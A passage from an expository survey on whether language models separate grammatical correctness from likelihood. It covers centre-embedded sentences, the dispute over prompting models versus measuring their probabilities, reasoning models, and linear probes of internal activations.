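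The assumption can still hold well enough across a large collection of sentences. Hu and colleagues need it to predict that the two sentences in a minimal pair will have correlated probabilities. The correlation would disappear if people became ten times more likely to get a message wrong every time it became ten times rarer, because all the faulty sentences would then be about equally probable. But an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so one that starts at 1% can rise by a factor of at most 100, while the probabilities of messages easily differ by a factor of a million. A varying error rate should therefore have little effect on the correlation across a whole benchmark, though it does matter for individual constructions like this one.

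We don't know how often the missing-verb error occurs in the text that models learn from. The error rate in published writing is probably lower than 50%, because a writer who gets lost halfway through a sentence can start again with something simpler, while people completing a sentence in an experiment have to keep the opening they are given. Editors also catch mistakes. Deeply nested sentences are so rare that a model has to rely mostly on what it has learned from other sentences.

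### What older networks wrote

Futrell and colleagues gave two LSTMs the same kind of opening, 20 with one nested clause and 20 with two. Each network generated nine endings for every opening by picking words at random according to its probabilities. The researchers judged the endings by hand. An ending passed if it had the right number of suitable verb phrases and each verb agreed with its subject, whatever else was wrong with it.

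With one nested clause, most of the endings were grammatical. With two, neither network could reliably produce three verb phrases. People show a similar pattern, but both networks did worse than people even on the easier openings. Their failures may therefore be due less to the illusion than to how poorly they had learned to handle clauses in general.

Another test swaps the two verbs in a nested sentence. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) compares "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" with "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". Artists paint and paintings deteriorate, so a model that matches each subject with the right verb should give the first sentence a higher probability. Wilcox and colleagues (2019) had already used this method on recurrent networks in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*,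 and found that the networks gave mismatched verbs lower probabilities.

A model might pass just because "painted" often follows "artist". The 2020 test therefore includes a harder version, "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated", in which "who lived long ago" separates "artist" from "painted". Both versions contain only one main level of nesting and use plausible meanings to reveal the structure, so they don't show what a model does when the correct structure has an unlikely meaning.

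### Two subjects, two verbs

Nested agreement is a more direct test because the correct and incorrect verbs differ only in number. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the outer subject, "keys", needs "are", and the inner subject, "man", needs "holds". A model has to keep track of a plural and a singular at the same time.

Lakretz and colleagues had reason to expect LSTMs to fail at this. They had found that networks trained on Italian Wikipedia relied almost entirely on a handful of units to carry a subject's number across intervening words. In 20 such networks, switching off two of the 1,300 units reduced accuracy to chance, on average, for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Other units also stored number, but each new noun overwrote what they held.

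This mechanism can handle only one long connection at a time. In the sentence about the keys, it stores the plural of "keys" until "are". That leaves only the short-lived units for "man", and "cabinet" overwrites them before the network reaches "holds". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. The Italian network behaved as predicted. When the two subjects differed in number, it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, so its accuracy on that verb was below chance.

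People also found the inner verb harder. Lakretz and colleagues tested 61 Italian students, who read sentences one word at a time and reported whether each contained a mistake. The students noticed slightly more than half of the errors on the hardest inner verbs, which had a plural noun in between. This result was only just distinguishable from chance (p = 0.028).

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) then tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English sentences. Transformers don't have to pass a sentence through a few units, and without the phrase "near the cabinet" the models did very well, with the largest close to perfect on both verbs. When those three words were added, all four models chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one in one condition. They stayed above chance on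 the outer verb.

The models failed on sentences that began with a plural, a singular and another plural noun, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets", after which GPT-2 tended to prefer "hold" to "holds". The two plural nouns make this mistake more likely, and so does the frequency of "hold", which also follows "to", "I" and "they". When the numbers were reversed, as in "The key that the men near the cabinet", GPT-2 stayed above chance. This suggests that some of the failure comes from a general preference for verbs without an "s". But the same preference would help a model choose "hold" correctly after "men", so GPT-2's results there may overstate how well it tracked the inner subject.

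### Did the people have an unfair advantage?

The words "unlike humans" in the title are based on comparing GPT-2 with the Italian students, who had a good deal of help. They read instructions, practiced on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and saw "Bravo!" or "Peccato…" ("Too bad…") after every answer. Over the two sessions they judged 540 sentences. GPT-2 received the beginning of a sentence, with no instructions or examples.

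Andrew Lampinen made the comparison fairer in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) by giving large language models a short prompt with example sentences. The prompt contained far less material than the students' training. The prompted models made fewer errors than the students had, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the students had seen. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that the students may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

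Another reason not to make much of the students' narrow lead over chance is how Lakretz and colleagues counted errors. They counted one whenever a student missed a mistake in a sentence, so someone who called every sentence incorrect would have had a perfect score. 50% is therefore not a clean baseline for guessing by the students, although it is for the models, which had to choose between two verbs.

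Lampinen's result removes most of the support for the claim that people can handle this kind of nesting but transformers cannot. But without examples in the prompt, GPT-2 still assigned the incorrect verb a higher probability, so anyone using its probabilities to judge grammar would have got the wrong answer. Lampinen's models were also larger than GPT-2, so the two studies differ in more than the prompt.

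When a prompt contains several well-formed nested sentences, another one is likely to follow, so a model that predicts text well should raise the probability of the correct verb. It is still predicting what is likely, not judging what is correct. But the model can benefit from the examples only if it can find the right subject in a new sentence, so the prompt shows an ability that was not visible in the model's ordinary probabilities.

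Hu and colleagues borrow an example from Lampinen's work on fair comparison, that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Likewise, people's poor performance on nested sentences at two words a second is weak evidence that English speakers lack a rule that allows nesting.

### Tests of newer models

In newer experiments, researchers mostly ask questions about nested sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models and a large group of English speakers on doubly nested sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". The question was "Who did the student like?" (the teacher). The prompts contained examples of the task but none with this structure.

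People answered 32.3% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both scored 98%, GPT-4.1 scored 90%, and Meta's 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 88%. Some small models did worse than people, including a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which scored 20%.

The human score partly reflects the test conditions. Each person saw a single test sentence, one word every half second, and had five seconds to answer before the response counted as wrong. A model could answer the question from the words "the teacher that the student liked" alone, without working out who called or who sat. A score of 98% therefore shows that GPT-5 can interpret the innermost clause, but not that it can match all three subjects to their verbs.

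Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models about every subject in sentences with up to six nested clauses. To separate structure from plausibility, they wrote 360 sentences, half of which describe sensible events. The other half have the same structure but give each noun a verb that suits a different noun. An implausible example with two nested clauses is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". The correct answer to "Who pedaled past the airplane?" is the train, although trains don't pedal.

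The table shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, performed on the simplest questions, such as what a given noun did or what acted on it. The model answered them without reasoning first.

| Nested clauses | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% |
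| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% |

The two columns are close for one nested clause, but by six clauses the gap is 38 percentage points. If Claude had matched subjects to verbs by structure alone, the columns would be about the same. On plausible sentences, Claude could often guess who did what from what usually happens in the world, which kept its score high even after it had become worse at following the structure. Frank would do much the same. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better on plausible sentences as the nesting got deeper.

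The scores on implausible sentences matter more for the question of correctness, and not all of them are low. With two nested clauses, Claude was 82% accurate, so it usually found the right noun even when another noun made more sense. That is hard to explain if it relied only on which events are likely.

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people do not rely on plausibility in the same steady way, but they have too little human data to support this. Only three volunteers answered questions about each of eight sentences. On plausible sentences, their accuracy was 39% with three nested clauses and 72% with four, an increase that probably reflects which sentences and volunteers were sampled.

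Understanding a sentence is also different from accepting it. A reader can work out what "The key to the cabinets are rusty" means and still know it is wrong. Amouyal and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and others in which language models, like people, treated centre-embedded sentences as ungrammatical. A model may therefore answer questions about a correct nested sentence and still rate the sentence as bad.

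### Do models find nesting difficult?

In the 2026 lecture, Katzir used centre-embedding to argue that language models lack the human distinction between competence and performance. People know the rule for nesting clauses but run out of memory when they apply it. Katzir said models show no evidence of difficulty with nesting, and that the errors they make are errors of competence. Ziv and colleagues add that models offer no good explanation of why people find each extra clause harder.

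Reading times support part of this. Oh and Linzen note that people slow down at "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and that language models' probabilities do not predict by how much. *STRUCTURALCOST* (Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown with 475 readers. It compared "The violinist leaves the stage" with versions with one or two nested clauses before "leaves", and used the verb's surprisal to predict the extra reading time.

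| Before the main verb | Extra time for people | Extra time that four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| that the conductor followed | 93 ms | −1.4 to 2.0 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 63 ms | −0.9 to 1.7 ms |

The models predicted almost no slowdown. They were small, old or both, but larger models in the same study did not match human reading times at the verb any better.

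Oddly, people read the main verb faster after two nested clauses than after one, which no model predicted either. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers may get used to the structure partway through the sentence. Alternatively, some readers may have lost track of the violinist by then and stopped trying to connect the verb to anything, much as in the missing-verb illusion. The data can't show which explanation is right because, due to a programming mistake, the study kept only each person's overall comprehension score and not their answers for individual sentences.

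But a model can have difficulty with a sentence even when the verb has low surprisal. Some verb is expected by the point where "leaves" appears, so "leaves" can have low surprisal even if the model has not linked it to the right subject. The accuracy scores do show difficulty. Claude's answers on implausible sentences got steadily worse as the nesting deepened, and GPT-2 went from near-perfect to below chance when three words separated the inner subject from its verb. Katzir's claim that there is no evidence of difficulty is therefore too strong.

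The claim that models make only errors of competence is also doubtful. If a model lacked the rule, a few examples in a prompt should not fix its mistakes on new sentences with deeper nesting, but in Lampinen's tests they did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on implausible sentences with six nested clauses rose from 43% to 92% when it could reason before answering. The usual reason for crediting people with more competence than they show is that they, too, can do better than they do under poor conditions.

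Researchers can even give a transformer something like a human memory limit. Oh and Linzen describe work that reduced the influence of common words a reader would probably forget. This brought the model's predictions at the main verb of deeply nested sentences closer to human reading times. The resulting explanation of the difficulty is much the same as Miller and Chomsky's, with one component that has learned the patterns of the language and another that limits how well the model can use them.

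## Does asking a model, or giving it more time, reveal knowledge that its probabilities hide?

A chatbot can answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?", and its answer can differ from what the probability it gives the sentence would suggest. In 2022 and 2023, such answers were often less accurate than comparisons of probabilities, and three OpenAI models accepted most of the ungrammatical sentences in one well-known test. Some large models now do better when asked directly than when researchers compare probabilities, and letting models reason before they answer corrects many errors on nested sentences. Good answers suggest that a model can sometimes distinguish what is correct from what is likely, but it is much less clear that the model uses that knowledge when it writes.

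### What a question tests besides grammar

Linguists call such an answer a metalinguistic judgement, because it is a statement about language. It depends on the probability of a reply instead of the probability of the sentence:

P("yes" | the question and the sentence)

A model could give "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" a probability of one in a trillion and still, when asked whether the sentence is grammatical, answer "yes" with a probability of 0.99. Length, rare words and unusual messages all make a sentence less probable, but they aren't reasons to answer "no". In principle, then, asking the model avoids the problems that make a cut-off on string probability fail.

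Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its grammar. The model also has to follow the instruction and distinguish "grammatical" from "sensible" or "well written". A fluent speaker who had never met the word "grammatical" would have trouble too. Models also tend to paraphrase or translate a sentence before judging it, as *Explain-then-Process* (2025) observed, and this often obscures the error. For example, restating "The key to the cabinets are rusty" as "The key is rusty" removes the agreement error.

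Models can also be biased towards answering "yes" when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. A model that always says "yes" gets half the answers right if half the sentences are grammatical. Other question formats can reduce this problem. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) had ChatGPT rate sentences on a seven-point scale in one experiment and pick the more grammatical of two in another. Picking one of two removes the "yes" bias, but a model may favour whichever sentence comes first. Researchers can correct for that by asking twice with the order swapped.

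Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models about sentences with measuring the sentences' probabilities. They used 735 minimal pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and six models, from one with 80 million parameters to two versions of GPT-3.5. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences nearly always gave better results than asking. Models that did better than chance when asked did better when shown both sentences together than when shown one at a time.

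They also asked models which word was most likely to come next in a sentence. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give each word the same probability with or without the question. The probabilities differed, and the gap generally grew as the task moved further from plain word prediction. A wrong answer can therefore mean either that a model has not learned a rule or that it has learned the rule but cannot use it to answer a question.

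### The dispute over eighty sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked this ten times for each of 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, from eight constructions.

Several of the constructions mislead people, which makes this a better test of Katzir's charge than most minimal pairs. One ungrammatical item, about a stolen trophy and an athlete whom a restaurant had hired as a spokesman, lacked a verb such as "won" to connect the athlete to the trophy. A grammatical item about an ancient manuscript, a grad student and a card catalog was just as hard to follow but had all its verbs.

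The models answered correctly 57% of the time. The table gives the figures for each model. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two, because exactly half of the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
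| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

Text-davinci-003 scored nearly perfectly on grammatical sentences, but it answered "yes" to almost every sentence. All three models still accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, by 11 to 18 percentage points, so their answers carried some information about grammar. Agreement attraction was the only construction in which they rejected the ungrammatical sentences more often than chance. This is a problem for Katzir's charge, because agreement attraction is the standard example of an error that is likely.

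The models also wavered. The chance that an answer differed from the model's previous answer about the same sentence was somewhere between 18% and 26%. Dentella and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were not applying any rule. But chatbots normally pick their words at random according to the probabilities, and that alone produces wavering. If a model gives one answer a probability of p and the other the rest, two answers in a row will differ with a probability of:

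2 × p × (1 − p)

For a model that gives "no" a probability of 90%, this comes to 18%. The same model would never change its answer if the program always took the more probable one. Changing answers therefore shows that the model's probability is divided between the two, which could happen whether or not the model has a rule.

Eighty native speakers, ten for each construction, judged the same sentences. They were far more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences, and their answers were more consistent. They also improved when the sentences were repeated, which the models generally did not. People could remember the earlier rounds, whereas a model can use them only if they are still in its context. Dentella and colleagues suggested that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meanings of the words.

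In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) disagreed. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities that the two davinci models gave to the sentences in each pair. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores on every construction except centre-embedding, where people had also done badly, answering only 47.1% of the questions correctly. If wrong answers to the question show that a model lacks a rule, they would also show that English speakers lack the rule for nesting clauses.

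They also thought that the wording had put the models at a disadvantage, because people had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply however they liked. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. The two davinci models still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. Some of the people's "errors" were doubtful. For instance, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had labelled ungrammatical.

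Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank pairs, and that no cut-off on surprisal sorted the single sentences well. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted as correct a reply in which a model wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" instead of just "C". No one would accept that as a judgement from a person. Their letter quotes only this reply, so we cannot tell from it how much such replies raised the scores.

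Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) called this a double standard in a longer reply, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. They argued that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so it makes no sense to ask which of two sentences is "more grammatical". They also said they had originally claimed only that the models they tested could not find the limits of grammar as well as people do in a judgement task.

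The narrow claim holds for the davinci models, which failed even with the improved instruction. But the 2023 article also suggested that the models had not learned the rules. The results from pairs are evidence against this, because a model with no information about a construction would not get nearly every pair right. The demand for equal treatment has some force against the phrase "human-like", which Hu and colleagues used to describe a comparison of people's answers with models' probabilities. It has less force against the claim that the models had learned something about grammar, which could be true even if they did not learn it or report it as people do.

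The same team, Dentella, Günther and Leivada, later retested the four constructions on which the earlier models had done worst, in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024). In September 2023, ChatGPT-4 answered 80% correctly, compared with 76% for people. It judged 93.5% of the grammatical sentences correctly, which implies that it was right on about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. That is better than chance, but the model still leaned towards answering "yes", and its lead over people came entirely from the grammatical sentences. The test sentences had been public for some months by then, so ChatGPT-4 may have been trained on them.

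ChatGPT-4 changed its answer 12.5% of the time, and people changed theirs 9.6% of the time. If every sentence were equally hard, then by the formula above ChatGPT-4 gave its preferred answer 93% of the time and people gave theirs 95% of the time, which is a small difference.

### What newer models do when asked

The advantage of probabilities over answers can reverse in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on about 1,000 minimal pairs. Comparing sentence probabilities gave more accurate results than asking for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but asking was more accurate for models with 70 billion to 405 billion.

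The two methods often failed on different pairs, though. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of answers agree as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Suppose each method is right on 90% of pairs. By chance, they would agree on 82%, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The kappa in the study was about 0.25, which in this example would raise agreement only to 86.5%.

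If a model answered questions about grammar by consulting its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. To test this, Song and colleagues included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a model that differed from it only in this way. The study therefore found no sign that models consult their own probabilities when asked about grammar, but it used open models, and others might behave differently.

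The finding matters for Katzir's argument that any attempt by a model to judge a sentence is based on likelihood. In one sense that has to be true, since "yes" is itself a likely or unlikely reply. But a kappa of 0.25 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model accepts a sentence because the sentence is likely.

The newest of these comparisons, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), tested 17 instruction-trained models with up to 35 billion parameters on stress, marked with capitals or other formatting. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to a friend, and nothing to anyone else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Both sentences are grammatical, so the results concern the methods being compared more than grammar.

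Comparing probabilities gave better-than-chance results for every model, but Gemma 4 31B did far better when asked to choose between the two sentences, getting up to 95.3% right. Pasternak's explanation is that chatbots seldom write words in capitals unprompted, so both sentences are unusual output for them and comparing the probabilities is noisy. When the model is asked to choose, the capitals are already in the prompt and it only has to read them.

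To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals with random symbols, as in "a $:#book#:$". Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for probabilities. Asking gave significantly better results in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and wording, up from 5. If the same holds for grammar, asking should help most with sentences that are correct but improbable. Pasternak suggests testing well-formed nonsense next.

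The models still had difficulty judging one sentence at a time. Their yes-or-no answers were the weakest measure with ordinary formatting and close to chance with the random symbols, although better wording might have helped. So the larger models in this study, like GPT-3.5 three years earlier, did better when they could compare two sentences.

Base models do even worse, as expected, because they haven't been trained to answer questions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gave six base models a few worked examples and then asked for a "Yes" or "No" answer. The models' answers were less accurate than the study's probes on every dataset, and the two smallest models were close to chance on BLiMP.

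The same study used a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to check 5,000 ordinary sentences and 5,000 copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Claude accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged copies. These figures add up to exactly 100%, so Claude may have been choosing between the two versions of each sentence. It was usually right, but random damage is much easier to spot than a missing verb in a nested sentence.

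### Why a chatbot's probabilities are different, and often hidden

A base model's probabilities are estimates of what people write. Companies turn base models into chatbots by training them on example conversations, and then usually by rewarding replies that people or other models rate highly. In a common form of this second step, the ideal result is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

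Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β controls how far the model may move from its old probabilities. If β is 1 and one reply earns 3 points more than another, its probability rises about twenty-fold relative to the other's. The new probabilities therefore depend on both how often people write something and how much the raters like it.

This could help grammar, since raters presumably dislike agreement errors, but they also care about tone, format and helpfulness. "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" is grammatical but would be a bizarre thing for an assistant to say. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* left out instruction-trained models for this reason, which may also explain why the chat version of Gemma 4 31B did so much worse on minimal pairs than its base version.

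Outsiders cannot compare many commercial chatbots' answers with their probabilities, because they cannot see the probabilities. Hu and Levy could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4, since OpenAI gave no access to token probabilities for its chat models. OpenAI later also removed the option to look up the probability of any chosen token in one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues used only open models because of such limits.

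If a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, researchers can only ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. They can estimate the probability of "yes" by asking many times, but ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate will be off by 0.2 or more about 30% of the time. Researchers also can't learn from the answers what probability the model gives to the sentence itself, so nobody outside the company can check whether the model's judgments merely follow likelihood.

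### Katzir's argument about time

People who get a sentence wrong can often correct themselves, because they already have the knowledge they need. Someone who writes "The key to the cabinets are missing" may notice the error on rereading, and someone who gets lost in a nested sentence can work it out with more time. Katzir argued in 2023 that nothing like this happens in a language model, because its behaviour directly reflects its competence, and so its errors come from flaws in its knowledge.

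Katzir's example was "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". The dog painted the cat, the cat taught the mouse, and the mouse sang. Katzir asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse did and what the cat did. It replied that the sentence was grammatical but made no sense, offered two possible readings, and said that nobody could tell which was right. Katzir told it to think a bit longer and answer again. It apologised and repeated that the question had no definite answer. Katzir concluded that "further time and resources are of no use to ChatGPT". (GPT-4 seemed to handle such sentences well, so it had no failures to examine.)

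One of the two readings was correct, apart from an added detail about a song. In it, the mouse sang, a cat had taught the mouse, and a dog had painted the cat. GPT-3.5 could produce the right analysis but did not settle on it, so it seems less likely that the model lacks the rule than Katzir's conclusion implies.

The instruction to think longer also gave the model almost no extra time. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can do more before answering only by writing more tokens first. GPT-3.5's reply mentioned "careful consideration", but it repeated its verdict without first writing out any reasoning that could have helped. A person who had to answer again at once, without looking back at the sentence, might not do any better.

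### What reasoning at length changes

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The working becomes part of the text from which they predict the answer, so the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = Σ P(working | question) × P(correct | question, working)

The sum runs over all the workings the model might write, and the model still produces both the working and the answer by predicting the next token. Suppose it answers correctly 40% of the time with no working. If it writes sound working 90% of the time, and then answers correctly in 95% of those cases and 30% of the others, it will be right 88.5% of the time.

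Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved greatly on deeply nested, implausible sentences when it could reason first, which is the kind of recovery that Katzir said models do not make. Hu and Levy had expected this in their 2023 reply to Katzir, where they pointed out that examples in the prompt or written reasoning can correct a model's errors.

Katzir could reply that the model is a fixed function from a text to a set of probabilities. On this view, the function gives the wrong result when the model answers directly, and the right result for a different, longer text when the model reasons first. Hu and Levy read the original argument in roughly this way. But if everything the function produces counts as competence, no experiment could reveal a performance error, and we learn nothing from the claim about what models know.

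Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, offer a more useful standard. Linguists infer people's competence from controlled data on their performance, and Futrell and Mahowald argue that the same inference works for neural networks. By this standard, a model that fails under one condition but succeeds under another has some ability that the first condition did not bring out.

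It is harder to say where a model's competence is. Hu and Levy proposed that it lies in the probabilities of sentences, and that answers to questions are performance. This fit the models of 2023, whose probabilities were usually more accurate than their answers. It fits poorly with the large models that Song and colleagues tested, whose answers were more accurate, because their performance would then exceed their competence. Pasternak suggests that probabilities are closer to a test of production and questions closer to a test of comprehension, and that neither is the model's true knowledge of the language. That fits the results better, although nobody has shown that the two draw on separate knowledge.

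### What a corrected answer shows

A correction is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the model does more than switch answers. "Try again" suggests that the first answer was wrong, and when there are only two possible answers, a model that always switches will correct all its mistakes but also change every right answer to a wrong one. A fair test would give the same instruction after both right and wrong answers, or compare separate runs with and without reasoning, as in the test of Claude.

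If the gain survives such a test and the sentences are new, the model must have had most of what it needed before it began to reason, because reasoning adds no outside information. But this may not be the knowledge it uses when it writes. Grammar books and linguistics papers explain how to find the head of a subject and match the verb to it, and a model could apply those instructions step by step. Similarly, someone who learned German from a textbook can check the case endings in a letter and still get them wrong in conversation. Pasternak describes the possibility that a model's explicit judgements rest on textbook facts of this sort, like knowing a bread recipe.

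Reasoning also does not guarantee that a model applies rules reliably. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tested models on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did best, but its accuracy averaged only 27.8% and fell as the grammars became more complex. English grammar may be easier for models because they have read so much English. If so, their success with it would come partly from familiarity, not just from reasoning.

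Frank, the marker who knows only what people tend to say, could do the same. He has heard people discuss grammar, so he knows that they call "The key to the cabinets are missing" a mistake even though they often say such things. His sense of how often people say a sentence would favour a different answer from his sense of what they say about it. He could remember the verdict on a famous example. For a sentence that nobody has discussed, he would have to work out what a careful speaker would say, and to do that reliably he would need something very close to Rita's rules.

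The most informative test would therefore ask a reasoning model to judge new sentences one at a time, some improbable but grammatical and others probable but ungrammatical. It would also need the probabilities that the same model assigns to those sentences, which only open models provide. If the model judged the sentences correctly despite assigning higher probabilities to the ungrammatical ones, it would be distinguishing correctness from likelihood, at least while answering.

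## Do a model's internal activations mark correctness separately from probability?

To produce its probabilities, a language model computes thousands of numbers for each token, called activations. These could separate correct sentences from incorrect ones even where the probabilities do not. In two studies from 2026, simple classifiers using the activations distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in many models, and they detected more than probability. But neither study tested its classifiers separately on likely errors and unlikely correct sentences. By changing activations, other researchers have found directions that control agreement, but no general mark of correctness that a model uses.

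### Three conditions

A model would represent correctness separately from likelihood if it met three conditions:

- Someone who sees only the activations can tell correct sentences from incorrect ones.
- They can still do this when the incorrect sentence is the more probable one.
- The model itself uses the information, so changing it changes the model's predictions.

The first condition is not enough, because correct sentences are more probable on average. Frank, the marker who knows only what people tend to say, would meet it, since we could sort many sentences correctly if we could read his sense of frequency from his brain. He would fail the second condition, because we would misjudge ungrammatical sentences that are likely. The third condition matters because a system can carry information that it never uses.

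### How a linear probe works

A model processes text in successive stages, or layers. Its activations for one token at one layer form a list of numbers, often 2,000 to 4,000 long. Researchers usually take the list at the punctuation mark that ends a sentence, because by then the model has processed every word. They use lists from sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical to train a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

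The simplest kind is the difference-of-means probe. It takes the average activations of the grammatical training sentences, μ₁, and subtracts the average activations of the ungrammatical ones, μ₀:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The result, θ, is a direction that points from the typical ungrammatical sentence to the typical grammatical one. For a new sentence with activations x, the probe's score is:

P(grammatical) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

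The dot means multiplying each number in θ by the matching number in x and adding up the products. If the total is above zero, the score is above 0.5 and the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical. Zero is the dividing line because researchers first subtract the overall average from each activation.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (4, 2). A new sentence with activations (1, −1) gets a total of 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

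Logistic regression, another common probe, has the formula σ(w · x + b). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to separate the training sentences as well as possible. The probe can therefore learn to give little weight to an activation that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to grammar, which a difference of means cannot do.

Either kind of probe weighs thousands of numbers, so it can pick up accidental features of its training sentences. A high score on more sentences of the same type would be weak evidence that the probe detects correctness. A better test is whether it works on errors it was not trained to find.

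### Probes trained on damaged sentences

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* used training sentences that no linguist had labelled. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from *The Wall Street Journal* and old books, and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deleting two words, for example, turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". The researchers then trained logistic regression probes to tell originals from damaged copies using the activations of six base models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, and kept the layer that did best on held-out sentences of the same kind.

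They tested these probes on BLiMP and two other English benchmarks. CoLA has 10,657 individual sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. For example, "Books were sent to each other by the students" is labeled unacceptable. SyntaxGym has 2,412 sentences built to test particular constructions. The table compares the probes with mean log probability, using approximate ranges across the six models.

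| Test | Measure | Mean log probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, within pairs | Accuracy | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, all sentences pooled | AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.63–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The probes improved most over probability at sorting unrelated sentences, a task probability does badly. They still made many mistakes, and on SyntaxGym the weakest probe was not far above chance. But they also detected isolated agreement errors, which random damage seldom produces. On BLiMP's subject-verb agreement sentences, the AUC was 0.60 to 0.64 for probability and 0.76 to 0.86 for the probes.

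One exception was ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply. On these pairs, accuracy in picking the right sentence was 82% to 89% using probability and 71% to 78% using the probes.

The researchers also tried the English-trained probes on six other languages, using the Llama and Gemma models. These are the AUCs for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of them:

| Language | Mean log probability | English-trained probe |
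|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Across the four models, the probe had the higher AUC in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Within Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability did better than the probe in all four models. In Russian, probability slightly favoured the ungrammatical sentences, but the probe still favoured the grammatical ones.

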